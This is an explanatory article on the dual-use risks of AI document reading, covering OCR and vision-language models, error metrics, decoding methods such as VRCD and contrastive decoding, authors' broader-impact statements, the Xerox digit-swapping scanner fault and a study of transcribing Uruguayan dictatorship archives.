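# Dual-use risk of better document and visual understanding, and the safeguards for sensitive document analysis

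## How machines read documents and why better reading counts as dual-use

Document understanding means extracting text, structure and meaning from images of pages, including their tables, forms, handwriting and figures. Hospitals, banks, courts and archives hold enormous numbers of scanned or photographed pages, and software that reads them spares people from retyping or searching them by hand. For decades this software relied on optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into machine-readable text. Newer systems often use a vision-language model instead, which takes images and text as input and generates text.

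Some researchers who improve these systems now list the improvement itself among the possible harms of their work. A capability is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Document reading is a clear example because an auditor and a blackmailer would want the same information from scanned bank statements. A less obvious worry is that people who mean no harm will come to trust a system because it is usually right.

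### From pixels to text

Suppose a hospital scans a one-page form containing the line "Dose: 50 mg". The scanner produces a grid of pixels, about 8.4 million for a letter-sized page at 300 dots per inch. Each pixel is a few numbers for brightness and colour, and nothing in the grid marks where the dose is.

A traditional OCR pipeline finds the dose in separate steps. One program detects the page's layout of blocks, boxes and table cells. Another splits each block into lines and characters and matches every shape to a letter or digit. A third program searches the resulting plain transcript for the number after "Dose:" or passes the whole transcript to a language model. *CMRAG* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such text-based methods as stable on meaning but weak on images and tables. It says models that work from the page image capture the pictures but often lose precise information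 in the text. The paper's system for answering questions about documents, also called CMRAG, uses both the text and the page image.

A vision-language model does not need a separate transcript of the document. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models that share one basic design. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, converts the page into a sequence of image tokens, each a list of numbers that summarises one patch of the picture. A language model then takes in the image tokens and the user's question and generates an answer in text tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

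The conversion greatly compresses the page. *Visual-Redundancy-Controlled Parallel Decoding for Diffusion-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and Meng, 2026) describes how LaViDa, the model in its main experiments, processes an image. The software makes one reduced view of the whole image and two to four crops of 384 by 384 pixels, then shrinks each view to a grid of 14 by 14 tokens. A square image becomes 980 image tokens plus 28 markers for the ends of rows. On a square form eight inches wide, each token from the detailed crops covers a patch a little over a quarter of an inch across, enough for three or four typed digits, so the "50" and its neighbours may well share a single token.

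For each position in the answer, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into the output text. The simplest version picks the most probable token, adds it to the answer and repeats. (LaViDa fills in several positions at once, and Yuan and colleagues' method changes which positions it fills first.)

Those probabilities depend partly on the image and partly on the language prior, which is the text a model would predict without the image. If the drug on the form usually comes in 500 mg tablets and the scan is faint, the prior can outweigh the image and lead the model to answer "500 mg". That answer is a hallucination, meaning output that the page contradicts or does not support, even if it sounds plausible. A simple OCR engine reading the same faint patch is more likely to produce something like "5O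 rng", which a clerk can see is wrong.

### Three scores, one misread dose

Researchers usually grade transcripts by character error rate (CER), which is the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the output from the correct text, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. If a system reads "50 mg" as "500 mg", it has inserted one character into a string of five, counting the space, so the CER is 20%. Word error rate applies the same calculation to words. If the system reads "take 50 mg daily" as "take 500 mg daily", it gets one of four words wrong, so the word error rate is 25%.

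Questions about documents call for a different score, because the system returns a short answer and not a transcript. The standard one is ANLS, the average normalised Levenshtein similarity. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other. For a correct answer $a$ and a system's answer $p$, at distance $d$, the score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{d(a,p)}{\max(|a|,|p|)}$$

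where the bars stand for length in characters. The score drops to zero if the fraction reaches one half, so that an unrelated answer earns nothing for a few shared letters. Where a question has several accepted answers, the closest one counts. ANLS is the average of $s$ over all questions, and papers often multiply it by 100.

On the misread dose, $d$ is 1 and the longer string has six characters, so the answer "500 mg" scores 0.83, even though it would be a tenfold overdose. The correct answer "fifty milligrams" scores zero.

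All three scores treat every character or word alike, but some items on a form matter far more than others. A critical field is an item whose misreading can change a decision, such as a name, date, dose or amount. On a 2,000-character page, the extra zero in the dose gives a CER of only 0.05%, even though the dose is a critical field.

Sun and colleagues found some evidence that average transcription quality is a poor guide to what a model can do with a page. They measured models' word error rates when transcribing images of text and compared them with the same models' accuracy when answering questions directly from the images. The correlation was only 0.238. They suggest that errors on a few critical tokens, such as an operator in a sum, may matter more than overall recognition. That is plausible, but their study also contains a competing explanation. When the text came as an image, the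 models skipped the step-by-step working and wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter, so a model could transcribe a problem perfectly and still get it wrong.

### An improvement that its inventors list as a risk

Yuan and colleagues tested their decoding method on several benchmarks, including DocVQA, a set of questions about page images. The method raised ANLS, a measure of how closely answers match the reference text, by 0.6 to 2.8 points over the usual decoding procedure, with a best score of 54.3 out of 100. Both the gains and the starting scores are modest, and they don't amount to a dangerous new capability.

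Their paper nonetheless has a paragraph on broader impacts. On the positive side, Yuan and colleagues note that the method improves output without further training and at almost no cost in speed. As a potential negative impact they write that better decoding can also improve systems in "settings where visual or document understanding errors affect users". The example they give is sensitive document analysis, meaning the machine reading of documents that hold private or protected information or that inform decisions about people's rights, health, money or safety. They ask for two safeguards:

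- Evaluation in the target domain before any high-stakes use. The target domain is the set of documents, users and decisions for which someone will actually use the system.
- Adherence to the safety practices and usage restrictions of the underlying model and datasets. A usage restriction is a licence term, provider policy, contract clause or technical control that limits what people may use a system for.

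Yuan and colleagues do not explain how better reading could do harm when fewer errors should help users, but their two safeguards each suggest a mechanism. Testing makes sense as a response to misplaced reliance: a clinic that would never have let an inaccurate system read its prescriptions may adopt a fairly good one, and the remaining mistakes then reach patients. Restrictions make sense as a response to exploitation, since a system that reads better is also more useful to someone who should not have access to the documents.

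Machine learning conferences have taught authors to think in roughly these terms. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced broader impact statements in 2020. NeurIPS (2021) then announced a longer checklist, intended to cover more of responsible research and fit better into the process of writing a paper. Under the guidance to the current checklist, which Sun and colleagues reprint with their answers, authors should consider three kinds of harm.

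A system can cause harm even when it works correctly and people use it as intended. For example, a letting agency runs an applicant's bank statements through a document reader, which correctly picks out a payment to a debt counsellor, and the agency turns the applicant away. A system used as intended can also cause harm when it makes mistakes, as when a hospital's form reader turns 50 mg into 500 mg. People can also misuse a system, as a thief would by extracting every name and diagnosis from a stolen archive of scanned medical files overnight. The guidance covers unintentional misuse too, so it would apply to a caseworker who innocently uses a tool built for searching slide decks to check the dates in asylum files.

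ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main conferences on language technology, puts the same division under "dual use" and asks authors to consider benefits along with harms. Its use of the term is broader than usual because it includes honest mistakes.

For a fixed set of documents, a more accurate reader makes fewer harmful mistakes. But every improvement also helps the letting agency and the thief, and so harms the people in their files. This is the best reason to call better reading dual-use, and it holds even if nobody trusts the system too much.

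### What other authors declare

Three other recent papers on document systems carry impact or ethics statements, and their authors worry about different things.

In *UniDoc*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that skims a long document at low resolution, picks out the relevant pages and reads only those in detail. On a benchmark with documents averaging 47.5 pages, it used 26,300 tokens per document, compared with 49,800 for reading every page at high resolution, and was more accurate (33.0% against 21.2%). They point out that these savings help auditors and lawyers but also make it cheaper to analyse personal, medical and proprietary records in bulk, which can enable surveillance. Until now, the human effort this required has helped protect such records. Xu and colleagues describe the danger more clearly than the other work discussed here, but they propose no safeguard against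 it.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) also raise the risk of unauthorised extraction from sensitive or copyrighted documents in their paper on *DocAtlas*, a system in which a model searches a document, reads selected pages and takes notes. They warn too of overconfident answers when the evidence is incomplete or the document itself is ambiguous or outdated, and their results give this some support. With GPT-5.4, DocAtlas raised overall accuracy on the same benchmark from 62.4% to 71.4%, compared with 65.8% for a human expert. But on questions that the document does not answer, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 68.6%, because the system more often answered when it should have declined. Wei and colleagues explain that partly relevant pages make abstention harder, meaning that the system is less likely to decline when the evidence is too weak. For legal, medical, financial and policy decisions, they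 tell users to check the cited pages and to treat DocAtlas only as an aid for finding evidence.

CMRAG has the strictest wording. Chen and colleagues write that nobody should apply the method directly in healthcare, law or finance, or use it for surveillance, and that deployment needs careful validation and human oversight. The warning about finance fits their results, since the system answered only 32% of the questions about financial reports correctly. But the paper also recommends CMRAG for company-wide search over reports, manuals and scanned files. A firm's scanned files include contracts and payroll, so this use overlaps with those the paper rules out.

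Sun and colleagues instead answered "N/A" to the NeurIPS checklist question on whether their paper discusses positive and negative societal impacts. They explained that the work is foundational, adds no new capability with direct negative implications beyond those of the underlying models, and benefits accessibility and document processing. This reasoning has some merit, since the models already exist and a conference that demanded a list of possible abuses for every technical advance would get boilerplate answers.

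The answer is still hard to defend on the checklist's own terms, because "N/A" means that the work has no societal impact, and better accessibility is a societal impact. The guidance excuses generic research, such as an algorithm that only trains neural networks faster. It doesn't excuse work with a direct path to a harmful application, and it gives the example of better image generation, which leads to deepfakes. Better reading of text in images seems much closer to the deepfake case, since a person exploiting private documents needs that ability. Sun and colleagues also report that a light round of extra training improved accuracy on text in image form by over 50%, while Yuan and colleagues declared a risk over two or three points. Whether a paper carries a warning seems to depend more on its authors than on the size of the advance.

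### Warnings without a tester, a threshold or an enforcer

These statements have large gaps as safeguards. Yuan and colleagues want an evaluation in the target domain but do not say who should run it, how many documents it should cover, which score it should use, or what result should stop a deployment. Chen and colleagues require "necessary human oversight" but do not say how much is necessary. The NeurIPS guidance suggests more concrete measures, such as monitoring for misuse and gated release, in which developers control who gets a model. None of the four statements commits its authors to either measure.

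Usage restrictions are weaker still, because there may be none to enforce. Yuan and colleagues checked the terms of everything they used and found no licence stated on the public page for the LaViDa version behind their main results. Its language model has an MIT licence and its vision encoder has an Apache 2.0 licence, neither of which limits what people may use the software for. Some of the test data has restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use of the ScienceQA questions, but a company doesn't need that data to read its own forms.

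The conferences don't fill the gap either. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist, and ACL Rolling Review does the same when authors systematically fail to justify their answers. An honest "no" with a reason is acceptable. These rules govern what authors disclose, but they don't bind people who later download the code.

The case for the statements rests on more modest expectations. Authors are usually the first to learn where a system fails, and if they didn't customarily write it down, a buyer might never learn that DocAtlas answers too readily. But they are badly placed to set an acceptable error rate, because a rate that is harmless in a search over slides could kill someone at a pharmacy, and the inventor of a decoding method does not know which of the two will adopt it. A written warning is also useful after something goes wrong, since an institution that had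 used CMRAG on medical records could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the problem. That claim is even harder to make when the warning is public, as the checklist answers of accepted papers now are under the rule in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*.

Better instructions might help too. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research*, a study of the NeurIPS statements, recommends guidance that shows authors how to connect a technical contribution to its consequences for society. For document reading, that connection is fairly direct. Even so, a hospital acting on Yuan and colleagues' advice would have to choose the test documents itself, decide which fields are critical, set the error rate at which it would reject the system, and give someone the authority to reject it.

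## How decoding methods change what a model reads from a page

The same model can read the same scan differently depending on the decoding procedure. Some procedures change the order in which the model finalizes tokens, including the one that Yuan and colleagues said could improve sensitive document analysis. Contrastive procedures change the token probabilities by subtracting the model's predictions for a damaged version of the image. Researchers disagree about whether contrastive procedures work.

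### One token at a time or several at once

Most vision-language models write from left to right, one token at a time. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, express the probability of a whole text as a product:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the tokens already written and, in a document reader, the page and the question. Greedy search takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. If "50" has a probability of 60% and "500" has 40%, greedy search always writes "50", while sampling writes "500" in two runs out of five on average. The randomness makes stories livelier, but it has little benefit when the answer is a dose.

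Diffusion decoding starts with a row of blanks, called masked positions. On each pass, the model predicts a token for every blank at once. The software commits some of those predictions, and the committed tokens become context for the next pass. A 192-token answer takes 192 passes if the software commits one token per pass, or 24 if it commits eight. Confidence-based unmasking, the usual rule for choosing which predictions to commit, selects the positions where the model gives its top token the highest probability.

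Committing several tokens at once is faster but can cause errors, because the model chooses each token without conditioning on the others. Suppose a model reading a faint line on a form assigns 40% probability to "50 mg", 30% to "5 g" and 30% to "10 g". The most probable number is "50", and the most probable unit is "g", at 60%. A decoder that commits both in one pass writes "50 g", which is a thousand times the most likely dose and a reading to which the model assigned zero probability. A greedy left-to-right decoder would have written "50" first and then, given "50", "mg".

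Yuan and colleagues measure this cost with entropy, the uncertainty in a prediction. For a set $S$ of tokens committed together, the error is

$$\mathcal{E}(S)=\sum_{i\in S}H(X_i)-H(X_S)$$

where $H(X_i)$ is the entropy of one token and $H(X_S)$ is the entropy of the whole set. In the example, the number has 1.57 bits of entropy, the unit has 0.97, and the pair has only 1.57, since the number settles the unit. The error is 0.97 bits. On a crisp scan the model would be almost certain of both tokens, and the error would be close to zero.

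Some researchers think documents suit parallel decoding. *Youtu-Parsing* (2026) argues that the image largely fixes each token of a transcript and that distant tokens depend little on each other. Man and colleagues (2026) agree in *DODO* but add that transcription leaves no room for rewording, so decoding a whole page at once easily becomes unstable. Their model decodes the page in blocks. Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *MinerU-Diffusion* that their diffusion reader was competitive with left-to-right models and held up better when they disrupted the meaning of the text, which suggests that it depends less on the language prior. However, according to *Prefix-Adaptive Block Diffusion for Efficient Document Recognition* (2026), earlier diffusion readers either still trailed strong left-to-right models on tables and other complex structures or had been tested mostly on plain text.

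### How VRCD chooses what to commit

Visual-redundancy-controlled decoding (VRCD), the method of Yuan and colleagues, changes only which positions the model commits in each pass. Its premise is that tokens predicted from the same part of an image often repeat the same information, so committing them together supplies less varied context than committing tokens from different parts. Suppose a model is writing a sentence about a prescription, with "50", "mg" and the doctor's name, "Patel", among the blanks, and the schedule allows eight tokens per pass.

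The software first forms a candidate window: it ranks all blanks by confidence $c_i$, the probability of the top token at position $i$, and keeps twice as many as it needs, here 16.

For each candidate, the software then takes attention weights from the model's final layer, which measure how strongly that position draws on each image token. It averages these weights and scales them to sum to one. Words such as "of" spread their attention almost evenly over the page, so they would appear to overlap with everything. To prevent this, the software subtracts the even share, $1/N$ for $N$ image tokens, discards anything negative and rescales the rest. The result, $q_i(u)$, is the share of position $i$'s remaining attention that falls on image token $u$.

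The overlap between two candidates is

$$o_{ij}=\sum_{u}\sqrt{q_i(u)\,q_j(u)}$$

which is 1 if they draw on the same image tokens in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Say "50" puts 80% of its attention on one patch and 20% on the next, and "mg" splits its attention evenly between the same two. Their overlap is 0.95. If "Patel" puts 10% on the second patch and 90% on the signature, its overlap with "mg" is only 0.22.

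Next, the software ranks all the pairs in the window, which gives each pair a percentile $R(i,j)$ between 0 and 1. A candidate's redundancy score is the average of its percentiles with the other candidates, weighted by their confidence:

$$r_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{c_j}{\sum_{\ell\ne i}c_\ell}\,R(i,j)$$

The weighting matters because overlap with a position that is unlikely to be committed does no harm. Finally, the software reduces each candidate's confidence according to its redundancy:

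$$s_i=c_i\,(r_i+1)^{-\alpha}$$

Yuan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.5. With a confidence of 0.95 and a redundancy of 0.8, "mg" would score $0.95\times1.8^{-1.5}=0.39$. With a confidence of 0.90 and a redundancy of 0.2, "Patel" would rank higher, at $0.90\times1.2^{-1.5}=0.68$. The software commits the eight highest-scoring predictions, and the model predicts the remaining blanks again.

The penalty leaves a candidate with at least 35% of its confidence, even at a redundancy of 1. But the percentiles are relative, so almost every window has a pair that ranks as the most redundant, even if no two candidates overlap much.

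All this depends on attention being a fair guide to where a prediction comes from. Yuan and colleagues tested this on 307 captioned photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Attention overlapped by 0.148 more for pairs of words about the same object than for pairs about different objects. When the researchers swapped in an unrelated photograph, the gap fell only to 0.073, so about half of it did not depend on the picture. Attention is therefore a usable but noisy guide, at least on photographs. The test did not include printed pages, where the relevant regions are much smaller.

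### Modest gains on documents

The main experiments used one model, LaViDa-Reason, with the same weights, prompts and schedules for every method. Two of the five tests, DocVQA and InfoVQA (which asks about infographics), concern documents. M³CoT and SQA-IMG test reasoning about pictures and diagrams, and MMBench tests general visual understanding. The table shows scores for answers of up to 192 tokens. The score before each arrow is for confidence-based unmasking, and the score after it is for VRCD.

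| Test | 8 tokens per pass | 4 tokens per pass | 2 tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 46.81 → 49.27 | 50.43 → 52.30 | 53.68 → 54.34 |
| InfoVQA | 28.95 → 29.93 | 31.70 → 32.61 | 32.93 → 33.06 |
| M³CoT | 36.43 → 37.94 | 37.68 → 40.38 | 34.81 → 39.60 |
| SQA-IMG | 55.68 → 60.09 | 57.11 → 63.38 | 50.04 → 58.64 |
| MMBench | 53.95 → 58.79 | 51.14 → 59.37 | 44.52 → 57.50 |

On DocVQA, VRCD's gain shrinks from 2.46 points to 0.66 as decoding slows down. Slowing down helps more than VRCD does, since going from eight tokens per pass to two raises the ordinary method's score by 6.87 points. A pharmacy with one prescription to read would do better to use more passes, but an archive with millions of pages might still want VRCD, because it reduced the number of tokens generated per second by only about 1.5%.

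Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger gains elsewhere to longer answers. Document questions usually have short answers, so few later tokens can benefit from better context, whereas reasoning questions need a chain of statements in which an early mistake spreads. In one M³CoT example about two samples of gas, the ordinary method committed the answer "B" at pass 123, before it had written down the mass of either particle. Its later working pointed to A, but B was already final. VRCD wrote out both masses first and committed A at pass 190.

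The largest gains in the table overstate the advantage. On MMBench, the ordinary method unexpectedly got worse as decoding slowed, and a 13-point gain over that failing baseline is weak evidence. When answers could be up to 384 tokens long, the baseline recovered, and the gain at two tokens per pass was about 3 points.

A simpler method, the margin rule, can match VRCD on some reasoning tests. It commits the positions with the widest gap between the two most probable tokens and ignores attention to the image. On M³CoT, with the longer answers and eight tokens per pass, it scored 34.11, against 34.24 for VRCD and 28.82 for the ordinary method. On DocVQA, the margin rule scored 46.85, almost the same as the ordinary method, while VRCD scored 49.27. VRCD's gain on documents is small, but it seems to come from the visual part of the method. The gain did not come from tuning on documents, because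 Yuan and colleagues compared values of $\alpha$ on M³CoT and MMBench and then used 1.5 everywhere.

### When two tokens share a patch but not a fact

VRCD treats words that share an image region as a sign of repetition. That is reasonable when three words all describe the colour of one car, but the hour, the minutes and the "AM" of a time in a table also share a region, and each gives different information. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the redundancy score can't separate these cases, so they use it to adjust confidence rather than forbid overlap outright.

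In one reported example of what can go wrong, a model was asked when a milking demonstration began, according to a printed schedule. The relevant row gave a start time of 9:25 A.M. and an end time of 1:50 P.M. The ordinary method committed "9", "2", "5" and "AM" together and answered correctly. VRCD spread the time over three passes, wrote "9:2:50 PM" and chose 1:50 PM.

This failure is worrying for documents because many critical fields look like that time. A dose is a number beside a unit, and a date is three numbers in a row. In LaViDa a single image token can cover several typed characters, so the parts of such a field are bound to overlap. In the prescription example, VRCD favors "Patel" over "mg", which would separate the unit from its number. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and the DocVQA average rose despite it. But the average covers all kinds of questions, so it could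 rise even if accuracy on times and doses fell.

### Subtracting the guess

Unlike VRCD, the older method of visual contrastive decoding (VCD) changes the model's probabilities on each pass. It targets errors that come from the language prior, which are a problem in document reading. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) found, for example, that a vision-language model tended to replace unclear or old-fashioned words with plausible alternatives.

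Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, illustrate the idea with a picture of a black banana. As they added random noise to the picture, the model's probability for "black" fell, and it came to favour "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas. The noisy picture thus exposes the prior, and VCD subtracts its influence. The model runs twice for each token, once with the clean image $v$ and once with a noisy copy $v'$. If $\ell$ is the model's raw score for a token, before conversion to a probability, then

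$$p_{\text{VCD}}(y)=\operatorname{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y\mid v)-\alpha\,\ell(y\mid v')\big]$$

Softmax is the function that converts raw scores to probabilities. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the subtraction, not VRCD's exponent, and Leng and colleagues set it to 1. They also apply a plausibility cut-off, which excludes any token whose probability on the clean image is too far below that of the top token. A token stays in the running only if

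$$p(y\mid v)\ \ge\ \beta\,\max_w p(w\mid v)$$

with $\beta$ set to 0.1.

Take the faint "50 mg" again, for a drug that usually comes in 500 mg tablets, with invented scores for just three tokens.

| Token | Clean score | Clean probability | Noisy score | Twice clean minus noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.0 | 59% | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 39% | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 2% | −5.0 | 6.0 |

On the clean image alone, "500" scores highest. Noise barely changes its score, which suggests that the score came mostly from the prior, whereas "50" loses 1.4 points because it depended on the ink. After the subtraction, "50" scores higher than "500", but "80" scores highest of all, although it was unlikely on the clean image and became even less likely with noise. The cut-off removes "80" because its 2% probability is less than a tenth of the 59% for "500". Of the two remaining tokens, "50" has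 a probability of 69%.

The correction works only if noise lowers the right answer's score more than the wrong answer's. If the noise had instead cut "500" to 2.0 and "50" to 3.0, the adjusted scores would have been 6.0 and 4.2, and VCD would have strengthened the mistake.

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, proposed a related method, M3ID. Instead of adding noise, it removes the image altogether, so the second run shows what the model expects from the text alone. It also strengthens the correction as the answer grows. Apart from safeguards that limit when the correction applies, the adjusted score for token number $t$ is

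$$\log p_t^{\text{image}}+\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{e^{-\lambda t}}\left(\log p_t^{\text{image}}-\log p_t^{\text{no image}}\right)$$

The bracket measures how much the image raises a token's probability, and M3ID favours tokens with a large increase. With $\lambda$ at 0.02, one of the values Favero and colleagues tried, the weight on the bracket grows from 0.02 for the first token to about 1 for the 35th and 6.4 for the 100th.

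The weight grows because models rely less on the image as they write more. *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this decline by comparing a model's predictions with and without the image. It also points out a problem for M3ID, which has less to subtract as the two sets of predictions converge. Short document answers have the opposite problem, because the first few tokens get almost no correction. For yes-or-no questions, Anand and colleagues count tokens from the image instead of from the start of the answer, which gives the first word a larger weight. The same adjustment would make sense for other short answers, such as a dose.

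### The case that the gains are spurious

Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised accuracy by up to 5.8 percentage points on POPE, a test that asks whether a given object appears in a photograph. But they compared VCD with plain sampling, which neither subtracts the noisy scores nor applies the cut-off. The cut-off discards improbable tokens, which makes sampling more like greedy search, so it might help even if the subtraction does nothing.

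Yin, Si and Wang (2025) raised this objection in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. They also argued that the methods shift answers in one direction, which can improve a yes-or-no score without improving the model's recognition of what is in the picture. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (July 2026) took the argument further in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They tested VCD and two related methods: instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which adds a misleading instruction instead of noise, and self-introspective decoding (SID), which gives the second run only the least important image tokens.

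The first experiment tested whether the correction distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Across 9,000 POPE questions, the model LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" incorrectly about 260 times and correctly 3,453 times. A useful correction would push the incorrect answers away from "yes" more than the correct ones. In random pairs of one incorrect and one correct "yes", VCD did this 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance, and it pushed 96.5% of the incorrect answers further towards "yes". ICD and SID ranked the pairs correctly 63.9% and 69.1% of the time. An artificial correction built to be selective scored about 88%, so the test can detect a selective correction.

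They then replaced VCD's correction with a single number, added to the score for "yes" on every question. The best such number gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy search and 85.04% for VCD. That result overstates how well a constant works, because they chose the number using the same questions. A fairer test used VCD's own average correction, without tuning, and still reached 86.48%. VCD's adjustments for individual pictures therefore made the answers less accurate.

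For longer descriptions, they measured the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. With LLaVA-1.5, the rate was 57.4% for sampling and 57.2% for VCD. It was 53.4% for sampling with the cut-off but no subtraction, and 50.0% for greedy search. When they replaced VCD's corrections with random numbers of a similar average and spread, the rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%.

This is strong evidence against VCD. The broader conclusion, that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination, is less secure. Bendre and colleagues argue for it partly on the grounds that the methods usually raise the scores of hallucinated objects. But only relative scores matter, since raising every token's score by the same amount changes nothing. With SID on LLaVA-1.5, the scores of real objects rose more, by 0.85 on average against 0.27 for hallucinated ones. The study also examined the internals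 of only one model, on one yes-or-no test.

### Results that survive the objection

Several papers from 2026 still report gains, and their baseline is the first thing to check. Anand and colleagues compared their method, CRoPS, with a form of sampling. CRoPS subtracts two sets of scores, one from a run without the important image tokens and one from a run without the image or the important words. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image from 57.0% to 39.5%, compared with 47.1% for M3ID and 53.3% for VCD.

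The same paper includes a fairer comparison with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations and involves no random draws. Beam search reached 50.7%. VCD did worse, as Bendre and colleagues would predict. M3ID and especially CRoPS did better, so less randomness alone probably doesn't explain their results. CRoPS's captions also included slightly more of the real objects than ordinary sampling did, so it wasn't simply mentioning fewer objects.

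In *MAD*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by removing randomness from every method they tested. Their system, for video with sound, prompts the model to classify each question as needing the picture, the audio or both, and sets the strength of each subtraction accordingly. It raised accuracy on one test of hallucinations from 73.5% to 81.3%. A switch from sampling to greedy search can't explain that gain, but the accuracy figures alone don't rule out a general shift towards answering "yes" or "no". An extended version of VCD again did badly, lowering accuracy on another test from 77.4% to 70.4%.

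Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the CMRAG team, provide the most direct evidence in *CONCOR*. They gave models 2,000 photographs, each with five possible objects to choose from, and compared the raw scores before any cut-off could affect them. For each photograph, they calculated whether the subtraction favoured the objects that were really there. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 on questions with one correct answer. AvisC, the fourth method, uses attention to alter the image information in the second run.

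| Method | Correction favours the right object | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | – | 71.1% | – | – |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

Across four models and two kinds of question, VCD lowered accuracy in seven of the eight combinations and left it unchanged in the other. SID and AvisC raised accuracy in all eight. ICD had inconsistent effects, and on one model it lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%.

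The differences became clearer when Chen and colleagues tripled the strength, $\alpha$. AvisC rose to 87.2% and VCD dropped to 63.3%. SID also fell, to 77.2%, because its mistaken corrections are large and grew along with the good ones.

Bendre and colleagues appear to be right about VCD but wrong to extend their verdict to every contrastive method. Subtracting a second run's predictions can help if that run makes the errors we want to remove, but adding noise to a photograph is a poor way to produce those errors. Tests on photographs of objects can't show whether noise works any better on documents. Noise that leaves a banana recognisable could erase the last zero of "500" and leave the "50" intact, and subtraction would then favour "500" whether or not the zero was there. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) has tested VCD on Greek and Arabic pages, with greedy search as the baseline.

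## Which errors remain when the average error rate falls

A better model or decoding method can lower the average error rate without removing the most harmful errors, which are the plausible ones that nobody notices. Such errors occurred before vision-language models existed, and one notorious case involved no text recognition.

### Scanners that swapped digits

In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the German computer scientist David Kriesel describes how a Xerox office machine altered a construction plan in July 2013. The plan gave each room's floor area in a box. The scan listed one room at about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it at 14. One figure had dropped from 21.11 to 14.13, according to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*. The false digits were sharp and neatly aligned, so nobody could spot them without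 comparing the numbers with the drawing. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, which stood out only because such tables usually list figures in ascending order.

The fault came from how the software compressed images. It cut each page into small segments, such as single characters, and grouped the ones that looked alike. To save space, it stored one segment per group and pasted it wherever the others had been. If a small 6 was grouped with 8s, the scan showed a perfect 8 in its place. A safer version of the technique also stores the differences between each original segment and its replacement, but the Xerox software seems to have skipped that step.

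HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* reported that Xerox at first said users would have to change two settings to reproduce the fault. Kriesel then reproduced it with the compression setting Xerox recommended. Within days, Xerox confirmed that an eight-year-old bug could alter numbers in every compression mode, and began to release patches. The fault affected hundreds of thousands of machines. The patches couldn't repair old scans, because the files no longer held the original shapes. In March 2015, Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2, the file format involved, for archiving, although Kriesel blames the compression software and not the format.

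The Xerox fault had a single mechanical cause, so a patch could remove it. Vision-language models produce similar errors because of their language prior, which is harder to remove because it also helps them read difficult pages correctly.

### 175 pages from Uruguay's dictatorship

The Berrutti Archive holds more than three million microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten reports by Uruguayan government agencies during the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use such archives to identify victims and reconstruct state violence, so a wrong name in a transcript could implicate the wrong person. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models transcribe these pages faithfully enough for this work.

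The researchers used 175 pages that Uruguay's national human rights institution had cleared for release. The images are pure black and white, with heavy noise and overlapping marks. The 17 open systems were four traditional OCR programs, ten vision-language models specialised in documents and three general ones. The researchers also ran one of the general models, Qwen 3.6, in reasoning mode, where it works through intermediate steps before answering. All the systems ran locally because the archive is too sensitive to send to an outside service.

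The researchers used the same prompt for all models that accepted free-form instructions, with directions to preserve the original spelling, not invent missing text, and mark any text they could not read as illegible. They compared each output with the correct transcript, ignoring formatting marks but counting mistakes in accents, capitals and punctuation. The table gives results for six of the 18 runs.

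| System | Median CER | Mean CER | Median word error rate | Mean word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% | 18.58% |
| Gemma 4 | 3.27% | 10.06% | 9.40% | 24.29% |
| Surya-OCR | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% | 19.13% |
| DocTR (traditional) | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |

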